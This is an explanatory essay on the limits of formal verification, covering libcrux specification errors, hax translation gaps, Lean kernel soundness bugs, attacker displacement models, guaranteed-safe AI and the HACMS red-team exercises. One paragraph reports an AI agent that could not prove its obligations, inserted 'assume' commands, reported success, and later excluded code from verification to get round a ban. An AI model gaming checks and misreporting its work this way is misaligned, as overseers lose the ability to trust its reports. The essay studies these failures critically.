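Symbolic Software explains two more of the four. The specification of ML-KEM encryption omits a conversion step that the code performs correctly, so the specification adds polynomials in two incompatible representations. A lemma states that certain numbers fit in a single bit, although they range from 0 to 4095, apparently because a developer copied it from the lemma for one-bit numbers. By default, the build skipped the proofs in "slow" modules, including the module with this lemma, and Symbolic Software found no script or automated test that turned them on.

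The remaining error is a wrong specification of multiplication. Proofs about the version of ML-DSA for Intel's AVX2 instructions take this specification as an axiom, which undermines them. ML-DSA is the standardised form of the Dilithium signature scheme.

None of the three errors that Symbolic Software explains gives an attacker anything to exploit, because the code was right in each case. Users did lose protection against future mistakes. If a developer had later broken the decompression code, the unchecked proof would not have revealed the mistake.

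Kobeissi sorts the vulnerabilities into five types of failure at the verification boundary and compares libcrux with the verified cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which takes some of its low-level routines from s2n-bignum. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in both projects, but large differences in how they are managed. The criteria were how systematically developers document the boundary, whether automated builds run the proofs, and how clearly users learn what the proofs cover.

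### Cryspen's reply

Cryspen answered on 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi published the first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, and that bugs should be expected in the unverified remainder. The evidence comes from HACL*, which Bhargavan helped develop and which has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years of use, developers twice found mistakes in its high-level specifications. Users more often found bugs in its small unverified part, which includes 1,800 lines of supporting C code.

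In the reply, Bhargavan admitted writing the faulty SHA-3 code, which never ran on the machines used for testing. Bhargavan described libcrux as a young, pre-release library that is only partly verified, and asked people to consult its developers before relying on it. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and invited readers to look for one. Symbolic Software wrote its post about the specifications in response to that invitation.

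Whether the statement was wrong depends on what "verified code" includes. If it means only the Rust functions, the three errors Symbolic Software explains do not refute the statement, because the functions compute the right results. But users value the label because they take it to mean that the code has a correct specification and a checked proof against it, and these modules had neither. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification of all the code before developers merge it. The build settings Symbolic Software describes contradict this. Kobeissi has the better case on this point, since anyone can inspect those settings.

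As of October 2026, Cryspen had posted no reply about the four errors on its blog since its February statement. The company did change some of its practices. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen promises an advisory for every release with bug fixes, starting in February 2026. The libcrux documentation has badges that show how much of each component is verified, and it warns that the Rust code around verified HACL* algorithms may not be verified. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains that a spin-off, CE Labs, took over the cryptographic engineering in June, which is why Kobeissi's later revisions refer to CE Labs.

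The two sides also argued over conduct. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of blocking its GitHub account and closing its proposed fixes, then merging the same fixes days later. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a commentary firmly on Kobeissi's side, reports that Cryspen submitted its own advisories in March. It quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* considered Kobeissi's behaviour disproportionate and not in good faith. In August, vuln.today listed fixed versions for several of the libcrux defects and no known public exploit.

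### Translating Rust for a prover

Bhargavan's reply also lists hax among the tools that libcrux users have to trust. In *hax*, Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues present a toolchain for verifying security-critical Rust programs with several provers. For libcrux, hax translates the Rust code into F*, where developers carry out the proofs. If the translation changes the program's meaning, a proof can be valid for the F* version but not for the Rust program that users run.

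In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) criticises this 35-step translation for having no proof that its steps preserve meaning. To demonstrate the gaps, Kobeissi wrote five small programs that compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning. The programs show what could go wrong in a library, but they are not bugs found in one. F* accepted three of the five in its full checking mode, according to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026).

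Overflow is the clearest case of a translated program behaving differently from the original. A Rust program compiled for debugging stops if a sum is too large, but one compiled for release continues with a wrong number. hax always translates the debugging behaviour, so F* can prove that a function either gives the right answer or, for inputs out of range, stops, even though the released program would continue with a wrong answer. Verified callers have to prove that their inputs are within range, so the danger comes from unverified code that calls the function.

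Another of the accepted programs contains a false assumption. Ed25519 signatures require the program to set one particular bit to 0 when it prepares a secret key. Kobeissi's version sets the bit to 1, then uses a hax command that makes F* assume the bit is 0. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so F* can now prove whatever the developer claims about the rest of the function. The problem is more a misuse of this command than a mistranslation, and reviewers can search for the command.

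The third accepted program implements the ChaCha20 cipher correctly, but hax's library specifies only that rotating a 32-bit number gives another 32-bit number. F* would therefore have accepted a program that rotated by 15 bits where the cipher requires 16.

The other two programs have loops that repeat until a random candidate is acceptable. In ML-DSA, such a loop discards signatures that would reveal information about the secret key. To show that a loop ends, a developer normally supplies a number that shrinks with every round. If the developer forgets, hax supplies the constant 0, and the prover has to show that 0 < 0. Kobeissi argues that F* then can't prove anything about what the loop does.

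A missing measure should make a full check fail, which is safer than accepting bad code. A tutorial on the same blog as Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) shows the same impossible goal arising in the Lean version of hax, then explains how to supply a better measure. Both of Kobeissi's loop programs failed the full check, though Symbolic Software attributes this to an unrelated limit of F*. The risk is that developers respond by switching off the check for the whole module, as Symbolic Software says projects with such loops do in practice.

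Kobeissi told the hax maintainers about the default measure before publishing. Cryspen has not directly answered the criticism in its posts about hax, but version 0.4 addresses part of it. That version's new Lean backend replaces the old translation engine with two other tools, Charon and Aeneas. Symbolic Software had said that Aeneas's approach, which starts from a later stage of the Rust compiler, was the way to close the gaps that hax could not otherwise fix. Translation into F* still uses the old engine. Cryspen reported starting work on the new backend in April, the month Kobeissi's paper appeared, but has not linked the work to the paper.

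Proof assistants can contain mismatches of the same kind. Lean lets users prove a statement by running compiled code instead of deriving the answer from definitions. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an enormously high position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The researchers combined the two results to derive a contradiction, then used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's proof-checking kernel was not at fault. If a user asks Lean which axioms the result depends on, the list includes an extra one, which shows that the proof trusts the compiler.

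### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A faulty proof checker is a worse failure because it leaves no such trace. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle let large, fallible programs search for proofs, then pass each proof to a small kernel that checks every step. The standard test of a kernel is whether it can be made to accept a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof. A kernel that accepts one can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

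Soundness bugs in proof checkers are rare but not new. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, and users have found proofs of False in Rocq with Claude's help. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, which seL4's proofs depend on.

The best-documented recent case concerns the Collatz conjecture. It says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. Lean accepted it and reported no suspicious axioms, but the proof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

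The bug was in how Lean's kernel handled nested data types, whose definitions place the new type inside an existing one. For example, a tree may consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the inner part with an auxiliary type, which it then checks. If the existing type took two parameters, a and b, but stored only values of type a, the parameter b disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the definition supplied for b.

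In that position, the Collatz proof put a nonsensical expression that reads a field belonging to one type from a value of an unrelated type. If the kernel wrongly accepts such an expression, it can lead to a contradiction. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the definition, but an author can write a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's release notes (2026) date the corrected version, 4.32.2, to the same day.

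The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust. nanoda did not have the kernel's bug and checked the parameter that the kernel neglected. But the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. When an expression read a field, nanoda did not check the name of the type that the field belonged to. The nonsensical expression exploited this bug, so nanoda accepted it, while the official kernel never checked it at all.

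nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

### What a second checker adds

When a proof has to pass two checkers, an invalid proof gets through only if both accept it. Adding a checker can therefore reduce the number of invalid proofs that get through, but can't increase it. The number falls to zero only if the checkers have no exploitable weakness in common, and nobody has shown that for Lean's checkers.

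Checkers can share a weakness because their developers copied code or made the same mistake independently. The part of lean4lean, another Lean checker, that handles these data types is a port of the official kernel's code, and it had the Collatz bug too. Three further routes to False came to light by September, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported them after searching with the company's internal models. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.34.0 describe the fixes and how other checkers fared:

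| Weakness in official Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz bug) | Not affected, but an older version accepted the disproof through a different bug | Affected |
| Remembered answers about equality | Rejected the false proofs | Not reported |
| Reading data out of a proof | Accepted the false proof | Believed to be unaffected |
| Overflow of a memory counter | Not affected | Not reported |

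The equality bug came from a shortcut: once the kernel had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it recorded that a equals c without testing that pair directly. But the kernel's equality test sometimes fails for things that are equal, so a direct test of a and c could give a different result. What the kernel accepted therefore depended on the order of earlier tests, and a carefully designed proof could exploit this.

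The data bug defeated both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a program must not be able to read data out of a proof. Otherwise it could read "true" from one proof and "false" from another and conclude that true equals false. Lean's kernel therefore checks whether a value's type is a statement before allowing data to be read from the value. When the check was inconclusive, the kernel treated the type as not being a statement and allowed the read. According to Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, several official versions accepted the resulting proof.

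The counter overflow was in Lean's runtime, the support code where the lean-zip test had also found an overflow. Triggering it required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The nanoda checker was unaffected because it doesn't use that runtime, which is a good reason to write checkers in different languages. Adding more checkers doesn't help with a wrong specification, though, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem should pass all of them.

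### Honest and adversarial provers

How much these bugs matter depends on who wrote the proof. A developer honestly trying to verify a program is unlikely to trigger a kernel bug, because the false proofs rely on strange constructions that ordinary source code does not produce. Lean's developers say that the three September bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for a project that checks only its own code. seL4 and CompCert are projects that check their own code, since their developers wrote the proofs to find out whether their systems were correct.

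An attacker who wants a proof checker to accept a false statement can search for the one input in billions that the checker mishandles. The attacker might be a supplier who has to deliver a proof with their code. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) also warns of malicious packages, which could introduce false results into any project that builds on them.

An AI agent can behave like an adversary without anyone intending it. While working on ML-KEM, Philipp's agent could not prove some of its obligations, so it inserted commands that told GNATprove to assume them, and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp banned this use of the command, and the agent began excluding code from verification instead. That could not be banned automatically because some code, such as network access, has to stay outside the proof. The agent had not broken the checker, but an agent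 that works only towards a passing result could end up exploiting a kernel bug in the same way. De Moura expects more such cases: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Users who receive proofs from strangers need a stricter procedure than running Lean on them. Lean's developers recommend *Comparator*, which exports the proof and checks it separately from the program that produced it, with nanoda as an optional second checker. This separation blocks some attacks but not all. In July, Patrick Hulin used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a kernel bug that could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 confirm that Comparator was not affected. However, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, released in August, list five definite soundness bugs, and two of them, including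 the Collatz bug, also affected people who used Comparator without another checker.

Lean's developers have since added checks to the kernel that would catch some malformed definitions even if an earlier check failed. They also turned the Collatz exploit into a public test, "nested-unused-param", which every correct checker must reject.

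## How attackers choose among the routes a proof leaves open

Attackers seldom have to fool the proof checker to get around a proof, because easier routes are usually open. When a proof blocks one attack, the attacker can give up or switch to a different method or target, a response called displacement.

An attacker who gives up on finding a buffer overflow in seL4 can try another method, such as a timing channel, or another target, such as a company with an ordinary kernel. The seL4 system's owner still faces the attacker after a change of method, but a change of target shifts the attack to another company. In an abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4, describes the goal of security as making attacks so costly that adversaries "focus elsewhere". That is good for Kry10's customers, but it reduces crime overall only if some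 of those adversaries stop.

### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled the contest between attacker and defender in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, with payment-card fraud as their example. A defender protects one asset against n possible attacks and can buy a separate defence against each. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows the true costs.

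The game runs in rounds. The defender moves first and decides which defences to buy, if any. The attacker then looks for the cheapest attack that is still open. If cᵢ is the true cost of attack i and G is the gain from a success, the attacker goes ahead when

min cᵢ ≤ G, taken over all undefended attacks.

In the next round the defender can block that attack, and the attacker then moves to the next cheapest one. The model has only one asset, so the attacker can switch methods but not targets.

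The published example has 25 attacks. The defender expects the cheapest to cost $15,000 and each further one $1,000 more, so the expected cost of attack i is

xᵢ = 15,000 + 1,000(i − 1).

A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. Suppose the attacker gains the same amount and the estimates are exact. Attack 11 costs the attacker $25,000 and attack 12 costs $26,000, so a defender who blocks the eleven cheapest attacks can ignore the other fourteen, which would cost the attacker more than they bring in.

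When cost estimates are uncertain, it matters when the defender buys protection. The table compares a defender who must buy everything at the start with one who can also buy in later rounds. The uncertainty σ measures how far true costs differ from the estimates, and the return on security spending is (losses avoided − spending) / spending.

| σ | Single chance: defences bought | Rounds with an attack | Return | Repeated chances: defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return |
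|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At σ = 1, a defender with a single chance to invest buys one extra defence as insurance. A defender who can wait buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks, but learns from each attack where to spend next. The figures imply that the first defender spends an average of about $18,600 per round and the second about $15,400. At σ = 4 and above, a defender with a single chance buys nothing, because no affordable set of defences is likely enough to block the cheapest attack.

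A proof requires most of its spending early, and much of that money cannot be recovered. Böhme and Moore found that such sunk costs make it worthwhile to buy more defences at the start when uncertainty is moderate. Their model leaves out another reason to invest early: waiting for an attack works only if the defender notices it and can then block it. A program that reads a key through the cache may leave no trace, and no software update can remove the prefetcher in the Apple M1 that GoFetch exploits.

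The model also includes only the defender's own losses. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that waiting for attacks can be rational for a company even when it is bad for everyone else.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 attackers are considering the same system. The first would gain 1 from a successful attack, the second 2, and so on up to 100. They can exploit a kernel bug at a cost of 10, a timing leak at a cost of 40, or a hardware fault at a cost of 90. Each attacker picks the cheapest open route and attacks only if the gain is greater than the cost.

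At first, all the attackers prefer the kernel bug, and the 90 with gains from 11 to 100 attack. After a proof eliminates the bug, the timing leak is the cheapest route left, but it is profitable only for the 60 attackers with gains from 41 to 100. The proof therefore prevents 30 attacks and shifts the other 60 to the timing leak.

More generally, if a proof raises the lowest cost of an attack from c to d, it prevents d − c attacks and displaces 100 − d. Its effect therefore depends on how much more the next route costs. The displaced attackers also earn less. When c = 10 and d = 40, attacks fall by a third, but attackers' combined profit falls by more than half, from 1 + 2 + … + 90 = 4,095 to 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830.

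Now suppose AI lowers the cost of exploiting the timing leak to 15. Then 85 attackers go ahead, and the proof prevents only 5 of the original 90 attacks. But if AI also makes it affordable to prove the timing leak is gone, only the hardware fault is left, and 10 attackers go ahead.

A proof can look more effective than it is when attackers switch to another target. If the original costs apply and attackers could make the same gains by breaking into another company's system for 20, then after the proof 80 of them would do so and nobody would attack the verified system. Its owner would see 90 attacks disappear, although the proof would have prevented only 10.

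A proof can reduce the number of attacks and still increase the total damage. If each use of the kernel bug does 1 unit of damage and each use of the timing leak does 2, the proof cuts attacks from 90 to 60 but raises the damage from 90 to 120. It reduces total damage only if each use of the timing leak does less than 90/60 = 1.5 times as much damage as a use of the kernel bug. Once AI has made the timing leak easier to exploit, that limit falls to 90/85, or about 1.06.

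The attacks that remain possible against a verified kernel are often less harmful than those the proof rules out. An attacker who can run code in kernel mode controls the whole machine, whereas the cache leak that remained on the Exynos4412 was so slow that copying a gigabyte would take about ten years. Copying a 128-bit key would take only about five seconds, though, and if that key decrypts the gigabyte, the leak may do as much damage as full control.

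### What access each route requires

Before exploiting any of the weaknesses in earlier sections, an attacker has to get into a position to do so. Four levels of access cover most of the cases:

| Access needed | Examples | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data | The oversized entry in lean-zip's archive, command injection in Verdi, Hertzbleed | Finding a system that accepts the data |
| Running ordinary code on the machine | GoFetch, cache attacks, most Rowhammer attacks | Getting a program onto the same machine |
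| Holding a privilege | The cache-maintenance crash and the virtualisation defects in seL4 | Controlling a component that has the privilege |
| Touching the hardware | Electromagnetic pulses against a microcontroller | Equipment, and time with each device |

Attacks that only require sending data are the most worrying, because the attacker can be anywhere and can try many systems. A malicious archive needs to arrive only once, but some of these attacks are harder. Hertzbleed needed more than a day of requests to recover one key.

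Attackers can often run code on the victim's machine, because cloud servers and phones routinely run code from strangers. Privileges are harder to get, because an attacker usually has to take over a trusted component first.

How often an attacker can reuse the work matters too. If an attack takes F to develop and m to carry out each time, its cost per target over n targets is

F/n + m.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a file-based attack and a hardware attack each cost 1,000 to develop. Sending the file costs 1 per target, and tampering with a device costs 50. Over 100 targets, the file attack costs 11 per target and the hardware attack costs 60. If AI cuts the development cost to 100, the file attack falls to 2 per target, but the hardware attack falls only to 51. Cheaper development therefore helps most with attacks that need little access.

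*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) describes how security certificates already account for attackers' effort under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. A product can pass with known, unfixed flaws if the evaluators decide that only an attacker above the certified level could exploit them. To decide this, they score the effort an attack would take, including time and expertise. AI reduces the time and expertise needed, but a certificate comes up for review when the product changes or its term ends, not when attacks become easier.

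### Cheaper search for flaws

Finding flaws used to require scarce experts. Sistany summarises an argument by Adam Chlipala, one of the developers of Granite, that this scarcity protected most software. Experts spent their time on the few programs whose flaws were worth the most, and other software was safe mainly because nobody looked for its flaws. AI removes that protection, though it also lets developers search their own code before release.

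There is good evidence that searching for vulnerabilities now takes less effort. On 27 January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL announced 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), a post from the security company AISLE, reports that the company's AI system found all 12, and that humans chose the targets but did not do the searching. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois sells formal methods and has an interest in alarming its readers, but the figure is about Mozilla's work, not its own.

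A search that finds hundreds of flaws can still miss the one an attacker has found. In an April 2026 newsletter, the security researcher known as the grugq quoted the hacking team Qrious Secure as saying that their browser exploit still worked after 271 bugs found by Anthropic were fixed.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which looked at a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. In Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*, Niels Provos, a former head of security at Stripe, argues that cheap discovery changes less than the headlines suggest, because companies already know of more vulnerabilities than they can handle.

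That may be true of an ordinary company, but a small verified system has few known flaws, and its remaining weaknesses are in the parts its developers did not prove. Cheap search is well suited to finding these weaknesses, as the lean-zip test showed. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers with AI will concentrate on open-source software, since flaws are easier to find when the source is available. The source code of seL4, HACL* and CompCert is public, so attackers can search their unproved parts this way.

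In terms of the weakest-link model, AI lowers the true costs of attack and may also make them harder to estimate. A defender using year-old estimates could be planning against the wrong attacks. Running the same AI search tools as attackers on their own systems would reduce defenders' uncertainty, at least for flaws in code.

### Cheaper proofs

AI has also reduced the work of writing proofs, as Philipp's work in SPARK showed. Sistany considers this the more important of the two changes. When developers find flaws one at a time, they must repeatedly decide which to fix before a deadline, and some of those decisions will be wrong. A proof that rules out a whole category of flaw requires one decision, and afterwards nobody can introduce such a flaw without the proof failing.

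Verified configurations of seL4 needed security fixes in July 2026, according to its release notes, so Galois is wrong to call a correctness proof "the last patch you need". Sistany warns that if a proof fails just before a release, developers may weaken the specification until the proof passes. This is hard to spot because it looks like engineering judgement. Sistany recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code.

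Proofs also do little about mistakes in a system's overall design. If the designers wrongly decide that one component may trust another, the specification will contain the same mistake, and the code can still satisfy the specification. Sistany suspects that many of the flaws left unfixed today are of this type, since they are expensive to repair and valuable to attackers. Writing a specification does at least force designers to state what each component trusts. Most software already in use has no specification to prove anything against.

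*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* (2024) suggests combining proofs with later discoveries through what it calls vulnerability-guided hardening. When someone finds a flaw that a security method missed, the developers work out why and improve both the method and the program. seL4's developers did this when the exclusive monitor leak led them to search for similar channels. This makes a reactive defence more efficient because one attack can lead developers to close several routes.

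AI-assisted search for vulnerabilities helps attackers most against programs they can send data to remotely. Proofs are also easiest to apply to these programs, because their inputs and outputs are well defined. Now that AI has made both search and proof easier, the case for verifying parsers, protocol code and kernels is stronger. AI helps much less with proving that a commercial processor keeps secrets, because the processor's design is not public.

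### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to make AI systems themselves safe. Critics doubt that a model can include everything that matters, which is also the main problem for a verified kernel. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a bound on the probability of failure.

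One example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is using AI to rewrite existing software and hardware in verified form, which would leave fewer flaws for cyberattackers to exploit. They grant that attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, and they propose extending the proofs down to chips and sensors that reveal any failure or tampering.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it guaranteed nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80%.

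Attackers can make the problem worse than this calculation suggests. An attacker who can no longer exploit the software can turn to whatever is left, whereas fixing the software does not make a parachute more likely to fail.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. A manufacturer might have added a back door or made a mistake, and finding either could mean taking the machine apart.

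Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection about models. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose there is reason to believe that it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps should then be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, a thousand steps are safe with probability of at least 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, the figure drops to about 37%. But ε is hard to know when an attacker can create the conditions in which the model fails, as with Rowhammer.

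They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prevent them. This doesn't follow for security, because an attacker needs to understand only one route well, while the defender's model has to cover every route. The GoFetch researchers had to understand a single prefetcher, but a proof that excluded their attack would have needed a correct account of everything in the processor that could leak a secret.

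Their last reply is stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them openly.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered Dickson and others in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a model need not be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the system is safe at every temperature below 50, the model doesn't need to predict the exact value.

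Speculative constant-time already uses this idea successfully for branch predictions. But a range of values helps only if the model includes the quantity, and the model left out the clock frequency that Hertzbleed exploited.

Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup if they differ. This is useful even with a proof, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can show that the model is wrong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, therefore goes too far when he replies under Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. However, a monitor can detect an attack only if it measures something the attack changes. During a cache attack the victim program's outputs are still correct, so a monitor that checks only those would detect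 nothing unusual.

Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to check whether a proof belongs to a particular machine, but accepts that users would still have to trust the hardware that performs the authentication.

The two sides are closer on ordinary software. Ammann thinks verified code could let defenders leave the "cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Ammann's claim goes beyond the evidence from existing verified systems. Proofs removed many flaws from those systems, but researchers kept finding new ones in the hardware and in code outside the proofs.

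Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, defended it in a comment under Ammann's post. He argued that proofs about a system's software are enough against attackers who can use only its digital channels, and that only physical attackers require a model of the device. Hertzbleed, GoFetch and Rowhammer do not fit that division, because they need only digital access but exploit the hardware's physical behavior or design. A proof about the software alone would not stop them.

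## Evidence on whether attacks move or stop

The example with 100 attackers used invented costs and gains. Learning what real attackers do when a proof blocks them requires counting their attacks. The best available evidence comes from staged attacks on aircraft with verified software, from payment fraud, and from research on burglary and other ordinary crime.

### Measuring displacement

Criminologists estimate displacement by counting offences in three places: where a defence was introduced, where offenders might go instead, and in a comparison group that the defence should not affect. The comparison group shows how much crime would have changed anyway. For software, write T₀ and T₁ for the attacks on a defended route before and after the defence, A₀ and A₁ for attacks on the alternatives, and C₀ and C₁ for attacks on the comparison group. The number of attacks prevented is then

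(T₀ × C₁/C₀ − T₁) − (A₁ − A₀ × C₁/C₀).

The first bracket is the number of attacks that the defence removed from the route it covers. The second is the number that it added to the alternatives. If the second is negative, attacks also fell on targets or routes that the defence did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proof cuts attacks on a kernel from 90 a year to 20. Attacks by other routes rise from 60 to 100, and attacks on comparison systems rise from 100 to 120. Without the proof, we would expect 90 × 1.2 = 108 attacks on the kernel and 60 × 1.2 = 72 by other routes. The proof therefore removed 88 attacks from the kernel and added 28 elsewhere, so it prevented 60 overall.

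That answer depends on the attackers being unable to reach the comparison systems. If the 20 extra attacks on those systems came from attackers diverted by the proof, there was no general rise, and the proof prevented only 70 − 40 − 20 = 10 attacks. A burglary study can use a distant town as the comparison because burglars rarely travel far. Internet attackers can reach almost any connected system, so it is hard to find a comparison group that diverted attacks don't affect.

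A full test would also have to measure the harm each attack does and include attacks that victims never noticed. None of the evidence below meets all these conditions for verified software.

### The HACMS exercises

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles, and a Red Team of professional attackers tried to break in before and after the rebuild. The aircraft among them were a commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

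*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the Red Team had the design documents and all the source code but was not allowed to touch the vehicles. The program assumed that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them on many vehicles at once.

The Red Team first had six weeks of access to the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then took over the flying. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the helicopter was compromised within an hour because of configuration and memory problems in third-party components.

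The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's own account, *HACMS*. They wrote the flight-control code in Ivory, a new language that rules out memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter would ignore any command that was malformed or lacked valid authentication. In the second phase, each aircraft's mission computer ran seL4, with the critical code in one partition and an unverified Linux system for the camera in another.

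| Vehicle tested | What the Red Team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Six weeks, source code and documents | Took control in flight |
| Original helicopter | The same | Compromised it within an hour |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | Six weeks, source code and documents | Could not break in by radio |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the Linux partition | Could not break in remotely or get out of the partition |
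| Both aircraft after phase 3 | Source code, and footholds in non-critical components | Found no exploitable flaws in the rebuilt parts, according to the defenders |

In one phase 2 test, the Red Team attacked from inside the quadcopter's Linux partition while the aircraft was flying. The attack destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working. DARPA reports that it repeated this kind of test on the helicopter with two pilots aboard, and that the Red Team again failed to break out of its partition.

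These results give a rough lower bound on how much harder the attacks became. If six weeks means 240 working hours, the time needed to break into the helicopter by the permitted routes rose from less than one hour to more than 240. In the earlier model's terms, the rebuilding greatly increased the effort needed for the easiest route in scope.

The proofs' contribution to this increase is harder to determine. The original quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, so ordinary encryption might have stopped the hijacking. Ivory prevents memory errors through its type system, much as Lean does in lean-zip. The tool that assembled the finished software was mostly unverified, and the helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. The Red Team also told the defenders which flaws it had found, so they knew what to remove.

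A third aircraft with the same redesign but no proofs would have helped separate these effects. The test of the Linux partition is the best evidence for verification itself. The attackers were given access to the partition, which they would normally have to gain first, and seL4's proved isolation then contained them.

### What the Red Team still found

The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, led the Red Team. Draper's final report, *The Fracture Project* (2017), calls the defenders' work revolutionary but lists weaknesses that remained at the end of the program.

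Some of the problems were in the specifications. One aircraft could violate its geofence, the boundary its software was supposed to keep it within. The Red Team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. A vehicle travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, and the deceleration in its model is 5 metres per second squared when the true figure is 4. It will start braking 10 metres from an obstacle but need 12.5 metres to stop, so it will crash even though a proof based on that model would be valid.

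Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the program had ruled out of scope early on. The Red Team also manually found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and resends it later. A replayed message is well formed and carries valid authentication, so rejecting malformed and unauthenticated messages does not prevent the attack. Draper then showed that its own model checker could find the same attack. Draper also warned that non-experts could misuse the verification tools and believe they had guarantees that they didn't.

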